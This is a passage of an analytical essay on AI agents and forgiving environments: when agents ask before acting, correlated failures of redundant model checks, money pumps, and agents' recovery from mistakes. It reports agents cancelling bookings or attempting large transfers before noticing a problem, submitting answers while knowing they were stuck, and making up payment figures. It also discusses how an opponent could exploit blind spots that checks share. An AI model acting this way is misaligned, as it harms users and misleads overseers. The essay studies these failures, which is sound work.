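| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
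| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is partly a result of strict scoring, since an agent fails if it misses even one fact. Claude obtained 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of getting each of four facts, it would get all four in about 14% of attempts. It would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. Like Go, the benchmark turns one oversight into a complete failure. In ordinary work, a colleague reviewing the result could often correct a single wrong guess in a few minutes.

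The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. Gemini asked many vague questions in the database tasks. In 45% of the cases where Claude failed to do what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better detector of unfamiliar situations would therefore help the GPT models more than it would help Claude.

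Most gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. When Claude had to ask its database questions from the task description alone, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs to know, and one that explores first needs to avoid changing anything it can't restore.

Training can improve when a model asks for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than the typical gaps in one field.

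The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use its models. On complex tasks, the coding agent Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. These counts don't show whether it asked about the right things, or how often it failed to ask when it should have.

### Agents are no more careful when they change something

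The theory suggests that an agent should ask for help when p × c is greater than q, where p is the chance that it is wrong, c is the loss from a mistake and q is the loss from asking. Suppose a question takes two minutes of a colleague's time. Asking about a file name that takes one minute to correct is never worthwhile. But before deleting records that would take 500 hours to rebuild, the agent should ask if it thinks the chance that it is wrong is more than 1 in 15,000.

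Current agents don't seem to make this distinction. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or contradictory records. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

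The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, models succeeded in 81% of the tasks where they should act but only 59% of those where they should hold back. They correctly held back at similar rates whether the task was to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5%), or only to report information (61.8%). The models were also no better at holding back on the tasks they were most able to do, so greater skill alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

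Some agents noticed problems only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook it, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

Lack of information explains only some of these failures. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in the result of an earlier step. Unlike KataGo, these agents had seen the reason to stop. Their failures should be easier to correct than a blind spot, because the agents don't need to discover anything new.

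Operators can require confirmation before any action on a fixed list, however confident the agent is, without waiting for agents to judge this better. Of the 541 tools in the simulated workplaces that Liu and colleagues built, 176 change something, so agents could use the other two thirds without confirmation. The person confirming would still need to see the relevant facts. For example, a request to approve a cancellation is of little use if it leaves out that the new booking is impossible. A Go program could not use such a list, because every stone it places is permanent.

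## Redundancy and failures with a common cause

A person who has to confirm an agent's action is a second safeguard behind the agent's own judgement. Ordinary work often has several more, such as tests, reviewers and backup copies. These safeguards make an environment forgiving if one of them usually works when the others fail.

### Three checks that miss the same errors

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if every check misses the same 5% of errors, at least 5% get through, however many checks there are.

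This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a simple formula for it. If a share π of errors gets past every check, and each of m checks independently misses any other error with probability α, the share that gets past all of them is

π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

With π = 5% and each check missing 10% of errors overall, α is about 5.3%. Two checks together then miss 5.3% of errors, and three miss 5.01%. Adding the second check therefore provides nearly all the benefit possible from extra checks, and three checks still miss 50 times as many errors as three independent checks would.

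Comparing the checks two at a time may not reveal the problem. Suppose each of three checks misses half of all errors, and any two of them both miss a quarter. Every pair looks independent, yet all three could miss anywhere from none of the errors to a quarter of them. Chen proves that, with three or more models, correlations between pairs can't determine how often all of them fail together, so that rate has to be measured directly.

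### Programs written separately fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task. All the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system. The program had to check 15 conditions on radar data, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

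The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Based on the experiment's statistics, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

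Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that independence is also very hard to confirm for highly reliable systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs, independent failures would coincide once in 10 billion runs, so testers would need tens of billions of runs to check whether the failures are independent.

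In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the failures came from one mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

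Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs averaged 173 failures. Voting also increased the share with no failures, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

### Language models share wrong answers

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had each picked a wrong option at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from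 different companies. As models become more accurate, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. With nine judges and r = 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/r, or 2.6 votes.

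The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone did so 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human judgements are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task.

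Agreement between models also depends on the question format. When Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions with answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 questions that every model failed. Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test can therefore make a group of models look more diverse than it is.

Parallel attempts have the same limitation. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which the agent keeps working on the code it produced for earlier requests. A single attempt completed a chain 51% of the time on average. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance, at least one of eight would succeed on 99.7% of chains, but at least one succeeded on only 71%. All ten models failed their first attempt at the same 16% of chains, whereas fewer than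 one such chain would be expected if their failures were independent.

A successful attempt is useful only if someone can identify it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### When one model checks another

A checker doesn't have to solve the whole problem, so it might catch mistakes that it would make itself. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that had written provably insecure code identified it as vulnerable in 70 of 89 cases when asked to review it. A review can therefore bring out knowledge that a model failed to use when writing. But all 89 programs were insecure, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag secure code.

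False alarms were a large problem in the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta. They asked each of the ten models to review equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, and the models were right only 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect programs, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Models are especially poor at checking their own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models checking answers about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when its source was hidden. Tests can also inherit errors from the code they check. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that tests a model generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently.

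Using a different model as the checker usually helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and measured how much more often an answer is correct once a checker has accepted it. The gain was larger when the checker came from a different model family than when a model checked itself, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more similar.

The checker's skill matters too. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems (*Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, 2026). The reviewer could rewrite the solution but couldn't run it.

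| Writer | No review | Reviewed by itself | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's solutions but broke 13 that had worked. Claude's reviews improved GPT-5.5's solutions a lot, but the results were no better than Claude working alone. A weaker reviewer can therefore make things worse if it can edit the work. It might do less harm if it could only point out possible problems for someone else to check.

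### Backups, outside tests and other employers

An environment can provide redundancy that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Suppose a company runs three copies of the same model on separate servers. If one server breaks down, the other two can continue, but all three copies may misread the same instruction and delete the same file. The company can restore the file from a backup whatever the reason for the deletion, if somebody notices in time.

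A backup can fail for the same reason as the original. If the agent's password also gives it access to the backup storage, one mistaken command can delete both. Redundant hardware has the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

An outside test provides separate information if it doesn't rest on the agent's assumptions. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied submitted work once their own tests passed, although those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Hidden tests written by the software's human developers caught mistakes the agents had missed. When agents were told that their work had failed verification and given one chance to repair it, the average completion rate rose from 51% to 59%.

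Other institutions can also provide redundancy. A person wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but may be rejected again if both use similar models to screen applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a market of up to 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

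Part of that 20% is not a mistake, since some applicants really are a poor match for the job, and sensible employers would agree that they are. But applicants whom the models misjudge have fewer second chances than the number of firms suggests, and no firm can see from its own results that the others are making the same error.

### What an opponent can do with a shared flaw

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, nearly a third of the groups of three programs failed on some inputs, almost always on about 419 of the million inputs tested. With random inputs, such a group fails about 0.04% of the time, which is good enough for many purposes. The experiment didn't include an opponent, but one who knew the flaw and could choose the inputs would make the group fail every time.

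If the three checks from the start of this section all miss the same 5% of accidental errors, they stop about 95% of accidents but nothing from an opponent who sends only the kind of error they all miss. If such opponents cause one error in ten and the rest are accidents, about 14.5% of all errors get through.

Redundant checks keep most of their benefit when accidents have causes unrelated to what the checks miss. For example, a broken disk is no more likely to corrupt a file that the reviewers misunderstand than any other file. But a difficult task can both cause an agent's mistake and make the reviewer miss it, so shared flaws can do more harm than this arithmetic implies, even without an attacker.

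Independence alone doesn't stop a patient opponent either. When three independent checks each miss 10% of cases, one case in 1,000 still gets past them all. An opponent who tries cases at random will find one after about 1,000 attempts on average, compared with 20 if the checks share a 5% blind spot. The opponent can then use that case repeatedly.

More diverse checks therefore mainly give defenders more time. That helps if the opponent has to attack in public, where a few hundred failed attempts would attract attention. It helps much less if the opponent can practise in private on copies of the checks, as KataGo's attackers could. A panel of different Go programs might not have slowed them much, since people have used the cyclic attack to beat programs from several developers.

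### Designing safeguards that fail differently

Designers can make safeguards diverse deliberately. Knight and Leveson concluded that giving the same task to separate teams may not produce enough diversity. They pointed out that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures or make them less likely.

Designers can also decide what happens when safeguards disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if their results differ. Such a system is unsafe only when both programs make the same dangerous error, though it sometimes stops trains unnecessarily. An agent at work can often also stop and ask a person to resolve the disagreement.

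Deliberate diversity has so far brought modest benefits for language models. Chen compared mixed groups of models with repeated samples from the best single model. Mixed groups scored about 2.7 percentage points higher when their members were similarly accurate. Groups with members of unequal accuracy often did worse than their best member because the weaker models outvoted it.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to choose diverse models without knowing which questions they get wrong. They compressed pairs of responses to ordinary prompts, much like making a zip file. Two responses take up less space together when their structures are similar, even after correcting for length and for how often each character appears. Model pairs whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers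 on ten unrelated benchmarks.

When Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models in this way, the groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of other groups of similar ability. Once the researchers accounted for structure, differences in meaning between responses did not predict fewer shared errors. Two models can therefore give different opinions and still get the same questions wrong.

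These experiments used fixed questions, not an opponent who trains against the whole group. Against such an opponent, a safeguard that works without detecting the attack may be more useful. For example, a bank can limit an agent's payments to $500 a day. If neither the agent nor the models that review its work can raise the limit, a fraudster who fools all of them can still take no more than $500 a day.

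## Money pumps when no single trader controls the market

A daily spending limit would also protect an agent caught in a money pump, where trades that each seem acceptable add up to a guaranteed loss. Philosophers use such trades to argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational, but how much these preferences cost an agent in practice depends heavily on who it trades with.

### Three swaps that cost 3

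Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash, and a trader makes three offers.

| Offer | Agent gives | Agent gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 | A | 97 |

The agent now has what it started with, minus 3. After 33 rounds it has A and 1 left.

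Comparisons that each look sensible can produce such a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays much more. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 over three changes that return the academic to the original contract.

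The pump has several requirements:

- The trader knows the agent's preferences well enough to make the offers in the right order.
- The trader can supply all three items, and nobody else offers the same swaps for less.
- The agent considers each offer by itself, without thinking about the next one.
- The agent never refuses a swap it likes, even as its cash runs down.

### An agent that looks ahead

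If a refusal ends the offers, an agent that knows all three in advance can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. If it held B at the third offer, it would pay 1 for A. So if it accepted B at the second offer, it would end up with A, having paid 3 in total, and it would rather keep C. It therefore pays 1 at the first offer for C, which it wanted, and refuses the second.

Gustafsson accepts this reply but describes another sequence of offers that defeats it. The agent again starts with A. The trader first asks for a payment of 1, and will make no more offers if the agent pays. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that too, to swap A for C. The agent knows it would accept C at the end, so at the second offer it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start, it is therefore choosing between B and keeping A for a payment of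 1. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays 1 to keep what it already had.

The agent loses here because it correctly foresees that it won't refuse the later swaps. A longer version of the sequence extracts more than $1,000,000 if the agent's preferences stay the same when each item comes with a little extra money.

Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole sequence of trades beforehand, since losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Real exploiters have no reason to observe this condition. The people who attacked KataGo used knowledge about it that its own evaluation didn't reflect.

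Gustafsson doesn't claim money pumps are likely to occur. On this view, whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet, so one possible pump is enough to show that their preferences are irrational. The argument therefore doesn't distinguish situations that arise by chance from those an opponent chooses, and it can't be used to estimate how much an inconsistent agent will lose.

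### An agent that refuses

Another defence is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. An agent that decides at the start to turn down every offer keeps A and pays nothing. Gustafsson objects that it would have to refuse C at the last offer even though it prefers C to A. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the pump only by giving up the preferences in dispute. If it refuses because it hates having been pumped, it lets a sunk cost influence its choice.

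These are objections to calling the refusal rational. Even if they are correct, an agent with a fixed rule against paying for anything it already owns or has recently sold would keep its money.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) challenges a different claim, that advanced AI agents will come to maximize expected utility because they would otherwise choose strategies worse than an available alternative. Thornley argues that no theorem establishes this. Money-pump arguments come closest, but they rest on assumptions that may be false.

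The main dispute is over incomplete preferences. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, even when the egg comes with an extra dollar. It might then swap the egg for the album, and the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This policy rules out the second swap, and it never requires the agent to act against a preference, because the agent doesn't prefer the cheaper egg to the album.

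A critic in an online discussion replied that a trader could swap such items in whichever direction completes a money pump, since the agent wouldn't object. But an agent that follows the policy refuses the swap that would complete the loss. To do so, it needs a record of past offers, which an agent that starts every session afresh may lack.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy and sees nothing irrational in departing from it, since the agent has no preference between the remaining options. Thornley can predict that capable agents will follow the policy if they have a good reason to adopt it and lose nothing by following it, even if rationality doesn't require it.

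Thornley's proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles, so it doesn't apply to the agent in the three-swap example. The policy would stop that agent at C by making it refuse B, which is worse than the A it gave up. But the agent prefers B to C, so once it refuses B, everything it could hold, including C, is worse than something it has turned down. Incomplete preferences are therefore much easier to protect from money pumps than cyclic ones.

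### Competing traders offer better prices

The trader in the example can charge 1 per swap only because nobody else offers the swap for less. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because they believe eating it will save their life. The mistake costs this buyer nothing, because competing sellers charge everyone the same price. But if the buyer believes only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes very expensive.

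*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market in equilibrium, consumers never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if their preferences change over time and they are wrong about their own future behaviour.

Laibson illustrates the result with a consumer who has goods for three days and always counts later days half as much as the present one. On day 1, days 2 and 3 seem equally important, so the consumer wants equal amounts for both. On day 2, the consumer wants to move some of day 3's goods to day 2. The table shows the amounts for each day when the consumer doesn't foresee this change of mind.

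| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader profits when the consumer changes plans and again when the consumer changes back, so the consumer loses about 6% of the original 6 units. Competing traders exchange the goods one for one, so the consumer changes plans twice without losing anything. Even the single trader cannot exploit a consumer who foresees the change of mind.

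The theorem requires that the consumer value each day's goods separately, though *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives an alternative condition that also protects consumers in a market. Both results concern tastes that change over time. They apply only by analogy to an agent whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment, but the effect on prices should be similar. If handling a swap costs a trader 0.05, competition pushes the price of a swap towards that amount, and a full round from A back to A costs the agent about 0.15 instead of 3.

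An agent that never stops would still lose its 100 in cash after 2,000 swaps, and it may find more chances to swap in a market with many sellers. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that once trading has a cost, losing sequences of trades are plausible only for agents that mispredict their own future behaviour. Foresight therefore matters more in a market with fees.

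Competition also doesn't prevent consumers from harming themselves. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so no trader has taken anything. Yet the new amounts are worse than the original ones by the consumer's preferences on each of the three days. This happens even if the consumer foresees everything.

A binding commitment on day 1 could prevent the loss, but Laibson warns that irreversible contracts are risky for anyone who might be making a mistake. An agent that can reverse its decisions to correct errors can also abandon a good plan.

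### Mistakes that competition does not correct

Consumers in Laibson and Yariv's model know what they are buying. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who judge a lottery by asking one earlier buyer, and buy a ticket if that person had a good experience. Suppose a ticket costs 5 and pays 10 one time in five. If people ask a random earlier buyer, a fifth will hear from a winner and buy, losing 3 on average.

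Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such people can be exploited in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. In an earlier version of the paper (2006), they add that the market limits the size of this exploitation. Competition can therefore cap this loss without eliminating it.

Hidden fees also survive competition. Laibson found a printer priced at $29.99, including its first cartridges, and estimated that printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost another $2,400. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they knew the ink price per page when they bought.

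A company may gain nothing by warning customers about a competitor's hidden fees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank account costs 100 a year to provide, and half the customers each pay 60 in fees they didn't foresee. Competition pushes the advertised price down to 70, so these customers pay 130 in total. The other half know about the fees and avoid them with effort worth 10, which brings their total cost to 80. A rival bank that charges 100 with no hidden fees attracts nobody by explaining this, because customers who understand the explanation can stay at the first bank, avoid the fees, and keep their total cost to 80.

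The bank needs only one fee and enough customers with the same blind spot. It doesn't have to know any customer's preferences or make offers in a particular order. Many agents running on the same model could be such customers.

Adding sellers may reduce markups surprisingly little when buyers misjudge what products are worth. Laibson reports that if these errors follow a normal distribution, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves the markup. With a million firms, the markup is still about a third of what it was with 10.

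### How much a trader could take from real households

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses supermarket records to find purchases that conflict with each other and estimate how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers.

Suppose coffee costs $2 a pack and tea $1 in one month, and a household buys three packs of coffee and one of tea. The next month the prices are reversed, and it buys one pack of coffee and three of tea. It spends $7 each time, although the other month's basket would have cost only $5. Each purchase suggests that the household prefers that month's basket to the other, so the two purchases conflict. A trader who could buy each basket when it costs $5 and sell it to the household when it costs $7 would gain $4, or 29% of the $14 the household spends.

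The records cover 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped food purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gives 325 pairs of periods to compare. They found at least one conflicting pair for 395 households. Searching for cycles of three or four periods added only one more household.

A typical conflict would let a trader extract about 6% of the household's food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household spending the average $213. But conflicts were rare. Households that had any had a median of two out of 325 pairs. Two typical conflicts come to roughly $50 over two years, less than 1% of the average household's food spending in that time.

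Even this figure may be too high, because the researchers used shelf prices and some shoppers paid less with coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the conflicts, and could not rule it out for any of them. But the method can also miss very disorderly behaviour. When they simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 showed any conflict.

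*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) also defends the extractable amount as a measure of how far a consumer departs from consistent preferences. The measure is useful for comparing households, but it doesn't show that anyone could collect the money. Echenique and colleagues call their trader a fictional character. A real trader would have to predict each household's conflicting purchases, store the food until prices changed, and persuade the household not to buy from the supermarket.

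### Waste without a trader

An agent can lose resources by reversing its own choices even when nobody gains from it. Thornley distinguishes exploitation, where the agent's loss is someone else's gain, from the broader case of choosing a strategy that is worse than an available alternative. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, studies consistency in an environment with only states and actions, and no trader.

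Suppose a software agent has cyclic preferences over three database designs, and converting from one to another takes 20 minutes. If it reconsiders after every conversion, it can spend an eight-hour day on 24 conversions and end with the design it started with. Nobody has to arrange the offers, because all three designs are always available and the agent's own comparisons determine the order. If it reconsiders only once a month, it spends four hours a year on conversions.

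This kind of waste depends on reversibility. If the agent could convert the database only once, it would waste at most 20 minutes on the cycle. When reversals are quick, the agent loses little at each step but can repeat the steps indefinitely. A Go player can't lose in this way because moves in Go are permanent.

The supermarket records also give a rough figure for waste without a trader. Afriat's efficiency index, an older measure, measures how far a household's budgets must shrink before its choices no longer conflict. Economists interpret the result as a tolerance for wasted spending. For pairs of periods, the median was 2.4%, compared with 6% for the money pump, because the index counts only the smallest cut needed to break each cycle, while the money pump adds up every step.

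### How much pressure towards consistency remains

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still imply some pressure on agents, despite the objections. The strength of that pressure depends on how the expected loss compares with the cost of becoming consistent. Suppose the agent with the A, B and C cycle could remove it at a cost of 10:

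- Against a single trader who charges 1 per swap, the repair pays for itself within four rounds.
- If the agent looks ahead and pays 1 each time it meets such a trader, the repair takes ten meetings to pay off.
- In a competitive market where a swap costs 0.05, it takes 67 rounds.
- Without a trader, the answer depends on how often the agent reconsiders and what each switch costs.

The pressure towards consistent preferences is therefore strong when one trader knows the agent's preferences and can keep returning, and weak in a competitive market with low fees. It was probably close to zero for the households in the supermarket study. Hidden fees and worthless assets can cause larger and more lasting losses, but those losses push an agent towards more accurate beliefs rather than consistent preferences. That push may have little effect, since sellers who profit from a mistake have no reason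 to point it out.

Even strong pressure doesn't have to produce consistent preferences. If the agent can limit itself to three swaps a day at no cost, the single trader can take at most 3 a day, and a rule against buying back what it has just sold would stop the three-swap pump before it completes a round. The remaining inconsistency may not be visible in a market. Nau and McCardle (1991) argue that the absence of sure profits describes the rationality of a market as a whole, and that individuals appear to optimize because they have adapted to it. An agent could therefore trade at consistent prices for years and still have cyclic preferences that a single well-informed trader could exploit.

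## Experiments on how language-model agents recover from mistakes

The chance to cancel a bad trade, restore a backup or try again helps an agent only if the agent uses it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how often language-model agents use such chances. None of them includes an opponent, so they provide evidence about how much harm ordinary mistakes do, but not about how often someone could provoke mistakes.

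### Tests rescue software agents that overlook their mistakes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 working in a computer terminal, 565 fixing software faults and 102 analysing biological data. They released part of the collection as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Two people read each run separately and marked the first mistake, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any solution. An agent counted as having recovered if it still completed the task.

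The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and the agent recovered in 30.5% of them. This recovery rate excludes another 588 runs that failed without any single decisive mistake. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct by itself, so checking only the end of the run would not have revealed a problem.

When agents fixed software, they overlooked their first mistake in 76% of runs but completed the task in 72%, so in at least 48% of runs they succeeded without recognizing that mistake. A failing test or an error message would expose the problem, and the agent could then repair it without working out what it had done wrong. In terminal work, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use, agents by contrast usually noticed the mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks.

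Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project often comes with tests that confirm a repair, whereas an agent in a terminal may know that something is wrong but be unable to check whether it has fixed it. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, and the researchers describe the comparison as directional. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without the feedback. Language models, not people, judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake. The overall recovery rate also depends on the mix of tasks, since nearly three quarters of the runs were terminal work.

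Agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven when there was no visible sign of trouble. The pattern was similar in all four software frameworks that ran the agents, so switching frameworks would probably not help much.

### Replaying a failure with hints

An agent may fail to recover because it didn't notice the mistake, didn't find where it happened, or couldn't repair it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, built a benchmark called OS-RecoveryEval to separate these causes. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on desktop tasks, most of which involve several applications. People identified the mistake that caused each run to fail and repaired any unrelated earlier errors.

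The researchers then replayed the run up to the mistake, or to a point 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, and let the same model continue from there for up to 100 steps. This produced 2,250 starting points. The model tried each one without help, then with a warning that it had made an error, and then with a hint that gave the error's location and type. The starting state was restored before each attempt.

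| Model | Starting points | No hint | Told that an error exists | Told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Three smaller models | 1,867 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Warning the models only that there was a mistake helped much less than telling them where it was. Even when told the location, the strongest models failed from more than half of the starting points, so repairing mistakes is also a serious obstacle.

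The hints helped with different kinds of error. When models took over immediately after the mistake, they recovered 48 times without help, 33 of them from slips such as a wrong click. A warning added 15 recoveries, almost all in cases where the model had misread the screen and then looked again. Telling models where the mistake was added another 23, mostly from bad plans. No model recovered from a bad plan without help. A wrong click usually shows on the next screen, but the screens that follow a bad plan can look normal for a long time. Half of all the mistakes stayed hidden for 17 steps or more.

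In one task, an agent had to audit someone's subscriptions, write a memo and draft a post about them. At step 14 it skipped seven payment records and made up charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both the memo and the post. Correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent would have to return to the payment records to find the true amounts.

Agents seldom go back like this. Hu and colleagues studied 1,539 starting points where a mistake had spread beyond the application where it happened. Without a hint, agents returned to that application 33% of the time and otherwise worked only on the later results. When told where the mistake was, they returned 93% of the time. In both cases, only about one in ten of the agents that returned completed the task.

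The models could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. At 25 steps after the mistake, when the screenshot that showed it had dropped out of view, no model recovered without help. But recoveries were already rare at 20 steps, when all six models together recovered from 5 of 247 starting points. If each model had kept its success rate from 20 steps, one would expect only three or four recoveries from the 180 starting points at 25 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 had only seven starting points at 25 steps, and GPT 5.5 had at most two. Losing sight of the evidence probably does make recovery harder, but the benchmark can't show that it makes recovery impossible.

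### What a collection of failures leaves out

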